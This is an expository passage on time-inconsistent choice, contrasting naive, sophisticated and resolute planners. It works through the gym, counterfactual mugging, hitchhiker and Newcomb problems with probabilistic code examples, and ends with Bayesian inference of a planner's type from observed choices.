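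Separability strengthens the objection. Suppose two people in the changing room have the same preferences and identical membership cards, but one just bought the card as part of a plan and the other just won it in a raffle. The resolute planner's program makes the buyer exercise and lets the raffle winner go home, even though everything that can happen to them from now on is the same.

The philosopher Brian Hedden's general theory of time-slice rationality supports the acting self. On this view, what a person ought rationally to do at a given time depends only on their state of mind at that time, and their earlier selves have no more authority over them than other people do. An old plan may still be useful as evidence. If the person was better informed when they made it, they should trust it as they would trust a knowledgeable friend. The person in the gym has forgotten nothing and learned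 nothing, so the plan gives them no evidence they don't already have. Hedden's view also removes much of the pressure to avoid preference reversals, since it does not treat a change of mind over time as irrational in itself.

The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra doubt that a person could sincerely adopt the resolute plan. According to Lotito, Karni and Safra find it more plausible to reject the plan as "self-deceiving" if the person at the desk knows they will prefer to go home. The two economists model the decision maker as a collection of agents, one for each point of choice.

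The sophisticated method does not require treating a person as several agents, however. Siniscalchi (2011) shows in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* that, for choices under uncertainty, the method follows exactly from assumptions about one individual's preferences over decision trees. A defender of the method can therefore accept that the person at the desk and the person in the gym are the same, and still deny that the earlier preferences bind the later ones.

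### Which moment counts as the start?

Anyone who thinks the agent should follow its first self's plan still has to say which self was first. Once in the gym, the agent exercises under `runResolute('desk', 0)` but goes home under `runResolute('gym', 0)`, so its choice there depends on whether the run starts at the desk or in the gym.

Suppose the student in the term paper example still has β = 1/2 and always sticks to the first plan, but could make that plan at different times.

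| When the student makes the plan | Week in which the student writes | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Before week 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Week 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Week 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Week 3 | 4 | 13 |

Each of these students follows a plan to the end. The naive student in the earlier example, who also spends 13, is a resolute student who makes a new plan every week. So the benefit of resolve depends heavily on making the plan before the temptation is near.

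An obvious remedy, starting the clock as early as possible, turns the hyperbolic discounter into someone who hardly discounts at all over ordinary periods. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1 per day, a person who is 10,000 days old and counts from birth would wait a day for any sum above $100.01 rather than take $100 today. The same person counting from today would need more than $200. The early start also asks the person to carry out a plan they never made, which weakens the claim that they are keeping a promise to themselves.

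A resolute agent in effect uses the date-based weights that Strotz contrasted with ordinary discounting. Its consistency comes from the fixed date, so a defender of resolute choice has to explain why that date matters.

One reply is that making a plan is a real event in a person's life, so the starting date isn't arbitrary. The buyer at the desk deliberated and decided, while the raffle winner did neither. This answers the worry for clear cases, but it helps less when a person's circumstances keep changing. Suppose that after making a plan, someone gets a job offer they hadn't considered. If they weigh it by today's preferences, they have reset the planning date, and if every surprise does this, a resolute person in an eventful life ends up behaving much like a naive one. If they weigh it by the preferences they had on the original date, they are applying an old plan to a question it never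 covered.

### Positions between foresight and resolve

Michael Bratman defends a more limited kind of resolve. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argues that because people depend on plans to get anything complicated done, there is general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He adds that planners should consider how they will see matters at the end of the plan, and should normally avoid changing it in ways they will regret.

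The person in the gym passes this test. A step later, someone who exercised has benefits worth 30 and someone who went home has nothing, so going home leads to regret. Because the test depends on regret at the end of the plan, it gives the later self a reason that does not rest on the authority of the earlier self at the desk. It doesn't solve the problem of the starting date, though. Bratman's condition concerns changes to an existing plan, so it offers little protection to a student who first makes a plan in week 3. He also allows that some regrets are misguided, so people can disagree about which ones should count.

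In more recent work, Bratman has moved away from the idea that a rational person acts against their present preferences. He suggests that when rationality favours the plan, the person may be under rational pressure to change those preferences. The person in the gym would then come to want to exercise.

Włodek Rabinowicz (1995) also allows preferences to adjust to a plan, and combines this with foresight in a policy he calls "wise choice". He argues that sophisticated and resolute choice conflict only because each makes an assumption that its defenders could drop. Sophisticated choosers assume that later preferences don't depend on the past, and resolute choosers assume that any plan can be treated as a single choice made at the start. A wise chooser accepts neither assumption, and recognises that a plan can change their later preferences but may fail to.

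A small change to the program gives a rough model of a person who is unsure of their own resolve. It is a simplification and does not reproduce Rabinowicz's theory. The line in `expUtility` that sets `simulatedDelay` becomes:

```
var simulatedDelay = flip(resolve) ? delay + 1 : 0;
```

`flip(resolve)` is true with probability `resolve`, the person's estimate of the chance that they will keep to a plan. Without noise, buying the membership is worth −1 + 2 × `resolve`, so they should buy it if they rate that chance above one half and go straight home if they rate it lower. At 0.75, buying is worth 0.5, and they would pay up to 0.5 for a device that made the plan certain. When `resolve` is 0, their forecast matches the sophisticated planner's. When it is 1, their forecast matches the one shared by the naive and resolute planners, which is correct for the resolute planner but not for the naive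 one.

So the advice to be resolute helps only to the extent that the person can follow it. Someone who believes their chance of exercising is 0.9, when it is really 0.3, will buy a membership they expect to be worth 0.8 but that is actually worth −0.4.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether resisting temptation requires plans. Their example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a person who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. No single extra second of surfing determines whether the memo gets finished, but enough of them will ruin it. On their account, the person only needs to stop in time, by sometimes doing something other than what would be best at that moment. They don't need to choose a stopping time in advance, or stick to it if they have. This suits long projects made of many small acts, none of them essential. It helps less with the gym problem,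 where a single act decides the outcome and the person in the changing room prefers to skip it.

### Personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2015) argues instead that people can resist a nearby reward because they often treat a present choice as a test case for similar choices later. A person may think that if they give in tonight, they will probably give in every night. They then weigh a whole series of rewards at once, and with hyperbolic discounting this can lead them to resist.

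A person with k = 1 who must choose between 60 now and 100 one step later values the 100 at 100/2 = 50, so they take the 60. If the same choice comes up every two steps and the person decides four of these choices together, the smaller rewards are 0, 2, 4 and 6 steps away and the larger ones are 1, 3, 5 and 7 steps away.

| Choices decided together | Value of the smaller rewards | Value of the larger rewards |
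|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 92.0 | 91.7 |
| 4 | 100.6 | 104.2 |

The smaller reward is worth more only in the first pair, where the discount curve is steepest. The curve is flatter over every later pair, so the larger reward is worth more there, and with enough pairs these differences add up to more than the first. Bundling choices never changes an exponential discounter's preference, because both values in each pair are those of the previous pair multiplied by δ².

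The gym works the same way. To someone in the changing room, one evening of exercise is worth −1, but two evenings, two steps apart, are worth −16 + 15 − 16/3 + 30/4 = 1.17. So a person who believes that skipping tonight means skipping next time too will exercise.

Ainslie calls the resulting resolutions personal rules, and compares the person's situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma against their own expected later motives. Unlike the resolute planner, this person acts at delay 0 and follows their present preferences. They need no reason to obey an earlier self, and no starting date, because each self measures delay from its own present. They keep the rule because they expect to lose something by breaking it.

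Without that expectation, the person would do better to give in today. If they could take the 60 just this once and still choose the larger reward on the other three occasions, the series would be worth 60 + 54.2 = 114.2, more than the 104.2 from keeping the rule. Assuming that keeping the rule today guarantees keeping it later, the person will resist today only if they think there is at least a 74 per cent chance that giving in would lead to giving in on all three later occasions.

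This explains why people look for exceptions. Ainslie discusses the economist Richard Thaler's story of someone who has just won $300 in a football lottery and is advised to invest it to raise their lifetime income by $20 a year. Most people find this advice odd, although the same person might feel bound to save $300 of ordinary salary. Ainslie argues that spending a one-off windfall sets no precedent, so it does not damage the person's confidence in their future self-control. On this account, a birthday works as an excuse for cake because it comes only once a year.

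Personal rules also need a series of choices with no known end. With exactly four choices, a person who has taken the larger reward once has three left, and the table shows that they would then prefer the smaller rewards, by 92.0 to 91.7. A person with foresight knows from the start that they will break the rule at the second choice whatever they do at the first, so keeping it at the first gains them nothing later, and they take the 60. The rule can last only while the person always sees enough similar choices ahead, as people usually do with food, money and exercise.

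### Binding oneself and caring about the past

Writers on resolute choice use "resolute" for two different abilities that lead to the same behaviour. One is the power to bind oneself. The person in the gym prefers going home, valued at 0, to exercising, valued at −1, but exercises anyway because they resolved to. The other is the ability to take the past into account when valuing options. The person in the gym values exercise at 2, as the self at the desk did, because they see it as part of a plan already under way, so they have no temptation to overcome. Lotito describes resolute choosers in both ways, as making a choice they disprefer and as evaluating their options differently from someone who starts afresh.

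The program cannot distinguish the two cases, because `agent('gym', 1)` returns the same act in both. The person's reaction could distinguish them if, for example, they reached the changing room and found that the exercise room had closed for the night. They would be relieved if they had been holding themselves to the plan against their preferences, since they would rather go home than exercise, but disappointed if their preferences included the plan.

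The objections to resoluteness depend on whether it is a power to bind oneself or a kind of preference. If it is a power, critics can ask where it comes from and why a person should use it against their own present wishes. They can also point out that people who lack it gain nothing from advice to use it, and need a commitment device or a personal rule. If it is a kind of preference, the person in the gym is doing what they most want and doesn't have to obey an earlier self. But then their preferences never reverse, so they aren't the hyperbolic discounter of the gym problem, who, once in the gym, measures every delay from that moment.

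Machina's argument about risk also relies on preferences that depend on the past. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related defence of people who violate expected utility theory. If a person's attitude to uncertain prospects is part of what they ultimately want, an argument based on how they fare over a series of choices cannot show that they are irrational. Whether this helps the impatient person depends on what they can plausibly care about for its own sake. A risk someone has run is a natural thing to care about, since it was a real part of what happened to them. Having made a plan one step ago, when another person in the same room made none, is a much weaker reason to value an evening's exercise at 2 instead of −1.

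## When is choosing a policy better than choosing an act?

A resolute planner chooses a whole policy once, while naive and sophisticated planners choose again in every state. So far, these procedures have led to different behavior only when preferences change. They can also do so for an agent whose preferences stay fixed, and the best arguments for choosing policies come from those cases.

### Two procedures that often agree

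The program below reuses `utility` and `leadsTo` from the gym program and sets `alpha` to 100 so that noise hardly matters. The weights are exponential, with δ = 0.6.

```
var d = function(t) { return Math.pow(0.6, t); };

var policies = [
  { desk: 'buy', gym: 'exercise', after: 'enjoy' },
  { desk: 'buy', gym: 'goHome', after: 'enjoy' },
  { desk: 'goHome', gym: 'exercise', after: 'enjoy' },
  { desk: 'goHome', gym: 'goHome', after: 'enjoy' }
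];

var worth = function(policy, state, t) {
  if (state === 'end') {
    return 0;
  } else {
    var act = policy[state];
    return d(t) * utility[act] + worth(policy, leadsTo[act], t + 1);
  }
};

var bestPolicy = function(state) {
  return sample(Infer({ model: function() {
    var policy = uniformDraw(policies);
    factor(alpha * worth(policy, state, 0));
    return policy;
  } }));
};

var chooseOnce = function(state, policy) {
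  if (state === 'end') {
    return [];
  } else {
    var act = policy[state];
    return [act].concat(chooseOnce(leadsTo[act], policy));
  }
};

var chooseEachTime = function(state) {
  if (state === 'end') {
    return [];
  } else {
    var act = bestPolicy(state)[state];
    return [act].concat(chooseEachTime(leadsTo[act]));
  }
};
```

`worth` adds up the discounted utility of following a policy from a given state, and `bestPolicy` applies the softmax rule to whole policies instead of acts. `chooseOnce('desk', bestPolicy('desk'))` compares the four policies at the desk and follows the chosen one to the end. `chooseEachTime('desk')` compares them again in every state and takes only the current act from the policy it chooses.

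With these weights the gym problem has no preference reversal, so both procedures buy and then exercise.

Theorem 1 in Skalse and Abate generalises this. Under exponential discounting, the optimal, resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are the same. "Optimal" here means best from every state, including states the agent never reaches. An exponential agent's ranking of policies doesn't change over time, so the resolute and naive planners rank them alike. For the sophisticated planner, the proof uses policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy's acts given its later acts. It stops only at an optimal policy, so a policy that can't be improved by changing a single act is already optimal.

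When the procedures agree, choosing acts takes much less computation. With two acts in each of 30 states, there are over a billion policies, but a planner that stores its results needs to solve each state only once.

The theorem also relies on Skalse and Abate's model of the world, in which the next state depends only on the current state and act, and the reward depends only on those and the next state. Nothing that happens to the agent depends on what it would have done elsewhere, or on anyone's forecast of its acts.

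`chooseOnce` and `chooseEachTime` can disagree because of changing preferences, new information or prediction. For example, when `d` is hyperbolic with k = 1, preferences change, so `chooseOnce` buys and exercises while `chooseEachTime` buys and goes home.

### News that turns a good policy into a loss

Vladimir Nesov posed the counterfactual mugging on the forum LessWrong in 2009. A stranger who predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On tails, the stranger asks the agent for $100. On heads, the stranger pays the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails.

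```
var payoff = function(coin, wouldPay) {
  if (coin === 'heads') {
    return wouldPay ? 10000 : 0;
  } else {
    return wouldPay ? -100 : 0;
  }
};

var value = function(wouldPay, seen) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model: function() {
    var coin = flip(0.5) ? 'heads' : 'tails';
    condition(seen === 'nothing' || coin === seen);
    return payoff(coin, wouldPay);
  } }));
};
```

The `condition` line discards every run that conflicts with what the agent has seen. Before the toss it discards nothing, so the policy of paying, `value(true, 'nothing')`, is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950, while the policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails it discards the run with heads, so only the loss from paying remains and `value(true, 'tails')` is −100.

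The agent's preferences about money haven't changed, and the only thing it has learned is true. The theorem doesn't apply because `payoff` on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

A sophisticated planner foresees that it will refuse, so it values the game at 0. Before the toss, it would pay up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to pay the stranger. Paying can still be the better policy if the stranger is fallible. If the stranger predicts payers and refusers each correctly with probability q, paying has the higher expected value before the toss when 5,000 × (2q − 1) is more than 50, which is true for any q above 0.505.

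### A driver who can tell

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a man is stranded in a desert with no money on him. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay $100 on arrival, and the driver can tell whether he sincerely intends to pay. Suppose rescue is worth $10,000 to him and being left behind is worth $0.

Once he is in town, paying costs $100 and gains him nothing, so an agent that chooses act by act refuses. The driver foresees this and leaves without him. In the desert, a planner like `chooseEachTime` would settle on the policy of paying in town, worth $9,900, and wrongly expect the driver to take him. A sophisticated planner would predict the driver's decision, since its simulation of the self in town returns "refuse". It would still be left in the desert, because no act available there changes that result.

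In the gym problem, foresight helped because the planner could decline the membership. Here the planner needs a new option. If it could sign a contract that made refusing to pay cost $200, it would pay in town. It would spend up to $9,900 on that contract. An agent that chooses a policy once and follows it gets the ride without a contract.

The hitchhiker who pays the driver is alive because he is the kind of person who pays, but the agent who pays the stranger on tails has lost $100 for a prize he could have received only if the coin had landed heads. So one can consistently accept the argument for paying the driver and reject the argument for paying the stranger.

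### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend the planner who does badly because she has no binding contract. In their main example, which involves neither news nor prediction, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that she has decided about all of them within an hour. She may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden.

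Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10. Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece won't influence her choices about the others. Then each piece adds its own value whatever else she does, so she takes them all. She is expelled and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing every piece would have given her 0.

Foresight doesn't help her, because there is no last piece from which to reason backwards. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help either, because the next piece will then be worth taking. If she could bind herself, she would fix some large number in advance, although no number is best because one more piece is always better. The binding would also have to be perfect, because with even a one-in-ten-million independent chance of lapsing at each later piece, she would be certain to lapse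 infinitely often.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and suffers only because she can't bind herself. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and considering only her interests. Each adviser gives good advice, but Eve is still expelled.

The idea behind this defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a bad result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Binding might mean having an extra option, like the hitchhiker's contract, or having willpower, as a resolute planner does. Only an extra option supports the defence, because an agent who uses willpower to carry out a plan that standard theory rejects has stopped following the theory.

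Meacham then argues that the principle is false. A desert with a contract on offer is a different problem from a desert without one, and doing well in the first is no answer to doing badly in the second. Omniscience would be useful too, but a theory can't be excused for its results on the ground that omniscient agents would avoid them. The excuse would work if no rule of choice could do better without binding. But Meacham describes one that can, and calls it cohesive decision theory. It scores each complete strategy by

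value(strategy) = Σ ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

The sum runs over every way w the world might be, where ic is the agent's initial probability for w, supposing it follows the strategy, and iu is the initial utility of w. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy gives for its present situation.

Under this rule the hitchhiker pays in town, and Eve may stop taking pieces. The rule requires no willpower or earlier promise, so it applies equally to someone who has never thought about the problem. This avoids an awkward feature of resolute choice, which treats people who made a plan differently from those who didn't.

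The rule can be bad advice for people who won't follow it. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. A sophisticated planner would stay at home.

### What an agent may treat as evidence

The case against the hitchhiker's refusal resembles an older dispute about Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take both it and a second box holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

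*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to agents that act and observe repeatedly. These agents add up utility over a fixed lifetime without discounting, so their preferences never reverse. Evidential decision theory then has two versions. An action-evidential agent treats its next act as evidence about hidden facts, while a policy-evidential agent treats everything it would do in the future as evidence. Causal decision theory has only one version, because an agent that regards its acts as interventions from outside learns nothing from them, whether it considers one act or all of them.

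The policy-evidential and action-evidential agents choose differently in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts like cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it, so an evidential agent who meets a kitten doesn't pet it. Now suppose the agent may or may not meet a kitten, and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it isn't infected, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count this as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

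| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb, binding contract for sale | no contract, one box | no contract, one box | contract, one box |
| Newcomb, may look in the box first | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Kitten, doctor available | doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | doctor, pets |

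The contract costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. With a nearly perfect predictor, it ends up with about $700,000 instead of the $1,000 it would get without the contract. It behaves like a sophisticated planner, which foresees a choice it can't otherwise prevent and buys a commitment device.

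Choosing a whole policy doesn't help in the kitten problem. The parasite is only correlated with the agent's policy, whereas Parfit's driver responds to it. The policy-evidential agent gives up a useful visit because of a choice it may never face. So a policy can deserve credit for an outcome when something reacts to it, but not merely because it is correlated with the outcome. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer, since causal agents do worse in the Newcomb problems and evidential agents in the kitten problems.

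All three agents update on what they have already observed, so the policy-evidential agent isn't a resolute planner either. The evidential agents avoid looking into the box because this updating would lead them to take both boxes once they had seen its contents. In the counterfactual mugging, either evidential agent would refuse to pay after seeing tails, because no policy can then be evidence for heads.

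Updating on new information can cost an evidential agent money. In an example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win. If the agent learns that it will win, the Red Sox bet pays more, and if the agent learns that it will lose, the Red Sox bet loses less. The evidential agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the series. An agent who decided in advance to bet on the Yankees every time and ignored the predictor would expect to gain $7.

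### Choosing as if nothing had been seen

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent picks the policy that is best by the probabilities it had before observing anything, and then follows it. In the mugging program, an updateless agent compares `value(true, 'nothing')` with `value(false, 'nothing')` even after it has seen tails, and pays. `runResolute` has the same structure, except that the resolute planner keeps its initial discount weights rather than its initial probabilities.

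An updateless agent still learns. In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. For example, an updateless agent whose policy is to take an umbrella if it rains will take one when it sees rain. Information is also less likely to harm an updateless agent than an evidential one. An updateless agent could look into Newcomb's box, see the million, and still take only that box.

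Working out the best policy is easy for a coin toss but hard in general. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no one had yet explicitly formalised updateless decision theory. One obstacle is that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself has to treat the copy's move as depending on its own, even though neither move causes the other.

### Why pay once the coin has landed?

An agent that sees tails cannot get the $10,000 whatever it does. Yudkowsky answers that an updateless agent never accepted that the rational act is the best one in the branch it is in. This makes the agent's position consistent, but it gives someone who does accept that principle no reason to agree.

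Meacham answers a similar complaint, that people should act on their current probabilities and not their initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, the complaint assumes what is in dispute. Meacham thinks choosing policies is justified only as far as its verdicts are intuitively right. The hitchhiker case therefore supports it well, but the mugging supports it only weakly, since many people find it absurd to pay on tails.

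Another argument is that a good theory shouldn't lead an agent to replace it. Before the toss, a sophisticated planner would choose to become an agent that pays. Soto calls a theory dynamically unstable if its prescriptions differ from those of its resolute version. A commenter objected that the sophisticated planner is consistent in the usual sense, because it plans to refuse and then refuses. The commenter also argued that Soto's definition begs the question by building agreement with resolute choice into the standard.

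Dai's version of the test, which doesn't involve resolute choice, is whether an agent able to adopt any decision theory would keep its own. The sophisticated planner fails this test in the mugging, which shows that it expects to do worse than it could. A defender can blame the situation, as Arntzenius and colleagues do in Eve's case. Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle is the best reply, because an available rule does better in the same situation.

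### Which beliefs, and from when?

Someone who chooses a policy by earlier beliefs has to say how early. In the mugging, paying is the better policy if the agent's probability of heads is above 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. Suppose that on Monday an agent thinks the coin is fair. On Tuesday, still before the toss, it hears from a reliable source that heads has only a 0.5 per cent chance. Paying has an expected value of 4,950 on Monday's beliefs, but 50 − 99.50 = −49.50 on Tuesday's. The agent will therefore pay on tails if it commits on Monday and refuse if it commits on Tuesday.

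This is the start-date objection to resolute choice, with probabilities in place of discount weights. Meacham agrees that a person's first beliefs would be an arbitrary choice, and prefers the beliefs the person ought to have with no evidence. That removes the arbitrary date, but people may disagree about what those beliefs are. The beliefs are also hard to use, since a person deciding whether to pay would first have to work out how likely the situation would have seemed before they knew anything.

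Another difficulty arises if the stranger uses a calculation instead of a coin, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. An agent that hasn't done the calculation can treat the answer as a toss-up, but one that thinks for long enough will know it, and it is unclear whether that agent should act as if it didn't. One commenter on Soto's post suggests that an agent choosing a policy should ignore its observations but take account of every calculation, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The drawback is that such an agent refuses to pay when the mugging depends on a calculation. Soto doubts that observing and calculating can be sharply distinguished. He also worries that other agents might ignore the distinction and still try to gain by committing themselves before they had thought.

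### What a policy chosen in ignorance loses

Soto accepts that choosing a policy in advance is right for an agent that wants to maximise expected value according to its initial beliefs. He worries about how good those beliefs are and what happens when several agents do this at once. He is thinking of negotiations between very capable AI systems, but the difficulty appears even in a simple game.

Two people can each hold out or yield. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one holds out, that person gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both hold out, both get 0. Someone who waits to see what the other has done will yield to a person committed to holding out, since 1 is more than 0. Each person therefore has a reason to commit before learning anything. A person who thinks the other will yield with probability q expects 3q from holding out and 2q + (1 − q) from yielding, so they commit to holding out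 if q is above one half. If both people think this probability is above one half, both commit and get 0, although either could have got 1 by waiting to see what the other did.

An agent that lets its acts depend on later information can respond well to that information, but others can exploit this dependence. Soto argues that no rule can settle how much dependence is best for every set of beliefs, because an agent must decide this using the beliefs it has before it learns more. Agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash. Updateless agents might do worse on average than agents that adapt.

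Yudkowsky argues in a comment that information shouldn't harm a rational agent unless some perverse agent punishes it for knowing something and loses by doing so. Soto answers that an agent who commits early to holding out isn't perverse, since it often gains. He also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem. Being smarter makes it easier to turn a desert into a city but not to beat a copy of oneself at the board game Go, and bargaining between equals may be more like Go.

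Another commenter defends a policy that remains open to revision. If the agent discovers a specific way its policy could do harm, the method itself may lead it to change the policy. If it knows of none, it has no reason to expect harm and might as well keep the policy. Revision helps with dangers the agent discovers in time, but not with a rival who has already committed.

Neither side has an experiment or a proof that settles the matter. The game above shows that early commitment can be disastrous, but how often depends on what the agents believe about each other. This danger doesn't affect the hitchhiker, who faces no rival and knows everything relevant when he chooses.

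### What this means for a hyperbolic discounter

The argument from news doesn't apply to the person in the gym, who has learned nothing since leaving the desk. It would apply if the hyperbolic curve came from uncertainty. Suppose an agent discounts only because a reward may disappear before it arrives. The rate of disappearance, λ, is constant but unknown, and the agent's probability density for λ is proportional to e^(−λ/k). The average chance that a reward survives t steps is then exactly 1/(1 + kt).

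With k = 1, this agent plans to wait for $110 on day 31 instead of taking $100 on day 30, as the ordinary hyperbolic agent does. If the reward is still there on day 30, the agent concludes that the rate is probably low. The chance of surviving one more day is now 31/32, so the $110 is worth about $106.60, and the agent waits as planned because it has updated correctly. The ordinary hyperbolic agent reverses because it goes back to a weight of 1/2 for a one-day delay. Its inconsistency comes from its preferences, so better handling of evidence wouldn't remove it.

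The argument from prediction carries over to some problems but not others, because an earlier self that foresees a later one is in the position of the hitchhiker's driver. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's film example, the week-1 self waits only if it predicts that the week-3 self will hold out until week 4. The week-3 self would rather go that week than wait, but it prefers waiting to finding that the week-1 self, expecting it to give in, has already used up the visit. So by its own present preferences, the week-3 self has the same reason to hold out that the hitchhiker has to pay.

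The gym case is different because the two selves don't share a standard. A person who would exercise gets into the gym and, once there, values the evening at −1. A person who would go home loses nothing, because their earlier self, if sophisticated, never buys a membership. The self in the gym therefore has no reason of its own to be glad that the desk self trusted it, and the argument for choosing a policy works only by the desk self's standard.

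Dai's test is also weaker evidence here, because Meacham considers it only for agents whose utilities stay fixed. Someone who cares about happiness now but expects to care only about money later would prefer a theory that kept them working for happiness, and that preference shows no fault in their current theory. The desk self likewise wants to be resolute because it knows its preferences will change, so the sophisticated planner's wish to be different doesn't count against it in the gym, although it does in the mugging.

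Meacham's rule has two versions, and only one would make the person exercise. The version above uses initial utilities, so it gives the resolute planner's answer. The other uses initial probabilities but current utilities. Under that version, the person would buy the membership at the desk but then not exercise, like the naive planner, because once inside they would judge every strategy by their new preferences. Keeping one's old beliefs is enough to pay the stranger on tails, but to exercise, a hyperbolic discounter would have to keep their old preferences too.

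The case for binding applies fully to time-inconsistent planners. Arntzenius and colleagues call it old news that binding helps people like Ulysses, who expect the Sirens to distort their values, and add that it can help people whose values never change. Meacham's objection also applies. A sophisticated planner would do well if it had a friend to fine it for skipping the gym, but that doesn't excuse the result when it has no such friend. But Meacham's remedy, like resolute choice, helps only someone who will follow the strategy when the time comes to act.

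## What do observed choices reveal about the planner?

Whether a commitment device, a personal rule or neither would help a person depends on what kind of planner they are, but an outsider sees only what they do. The programs so far take a planner's utilities, discount rate, noise and type, and return the probability of each act. An observer has to infer those inputs from the planner's acts.

### Running the program backwards

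Evans and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. They describe a possible planner, θ, by its utilities, its beliefs about the world, its discount rate k, its noise parameter α and its type. The type says whether the planner discounts at all and, if it does, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Each θ gets a prior probability, and the observed acts update it:

P(θ | acts) ∝ P(acts | θ) × P(θ)

The choice rule already gives P(acts | θ), so the inference needs only a few lines around the existing program. Suppose an observer sees someone buy the gym membership and then go home without exercising. The observer knows everything except the person's type and thinks the two types are equally likely. In the version below, `agent` and `expUtility` take an extra argument describing the planner, which includes k, α and the type.

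```
var posterior = Infer({ model: function() {
  var planner = { sophisticated: flip(0.5), k: 1, alpha: 1 };
  observe(agent(planner, 'desk', 0), 'buy');
  observe(agent(planner, 'gym', 0), 'goHome');
  return planner.sophisticated;
} });
```

`observe` multiplies a run's weight by the probability that the planner in that run would have done what the person did. Both calls use delay 0, as `run` does. Buying has probability 0.68 for the naive planner and 0.39 for the sophisticated one, which raises the probability that the person is naive from 0.5 to 0.64. Going home has probability 0.73 for either type, so the second observation doesn't help distinguish them. Three unused memberships raise the probability that the person is naive to 0.85. With α = 5 instead of 1, one unused membership raises it above 0.99, because a sophisticated planner with so little noise hardly ever buys.

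An observer who also doesn't know how much the person values fitness can learn about it from the same choices. If the benefit of exercise is B, and the person is naive and makes no errors, then buying the membership means that exercise looked worth more than the price from the desk. So −8 + B/3 > 1, and B is above 27. The person then went home instead of exercising, so −16 + B/2 < 0, and B is below 32. The person therefore values fitness a good deal, although they never exercised.

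### What the route to the donut shows

We can similarly infer from Alice's walk that she prefers the vegetarian café to a donut, but not by enough to resist a donut nearby. She set off towards the café by the short route and ended up in the donut store on the way. With the distances used earlier, k = 1 and a donut worth 10, she could have walked to a closer donut store for a discounted value of 10/5 = 2. Since she headed for the café, 9 steps away, it must be worth more than 20. She went into the donut store when it was one step away and the café was 5 steps away, so the café must be worth less than 30.

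Evans and colleagues get this pattern from their full model, which also considers planners who make large random errors. They infer from Alice's route that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive, and that if she is naive, her utility for the café falls in a range just above her utility for a donut. The model gives each restaurant an immediate utility and a delayed utility one step later, so it can represent food that is tempting up close and disappointing afterwards. The priors are uniform over bounded ranges, which the program divides into a grid and searches exhaustively.

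Beth took the long route of 11 steps, so reaching the café that way must have been worth more to her than going to the closer donut store. She avoided the short route, so she must have expected to give in to temptation on it. Both conditions depend on k, so her detour constrains her preferences and k jointly.

| Discount rate k | Café worth at least | Café worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17.8 | 16.7 (impossible) |
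| 0.5 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 36.7 |

A person with k = 0.2 who liked the café enough to take the detour would not have needed it. The observer can't determine k or the utility separately, but can learn which values of the two are compatible. The model's posterior has the same dependence between k and the utility.

A false belief could also explain Beth's route. Suppose a noodle shop on the route is closed and the observer doesn't know whether she knew. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. If she probably thought the shop was open, her route suggests a high utility for noodles. If she probably knew it was closed, her route doesn't show how much she likes them.

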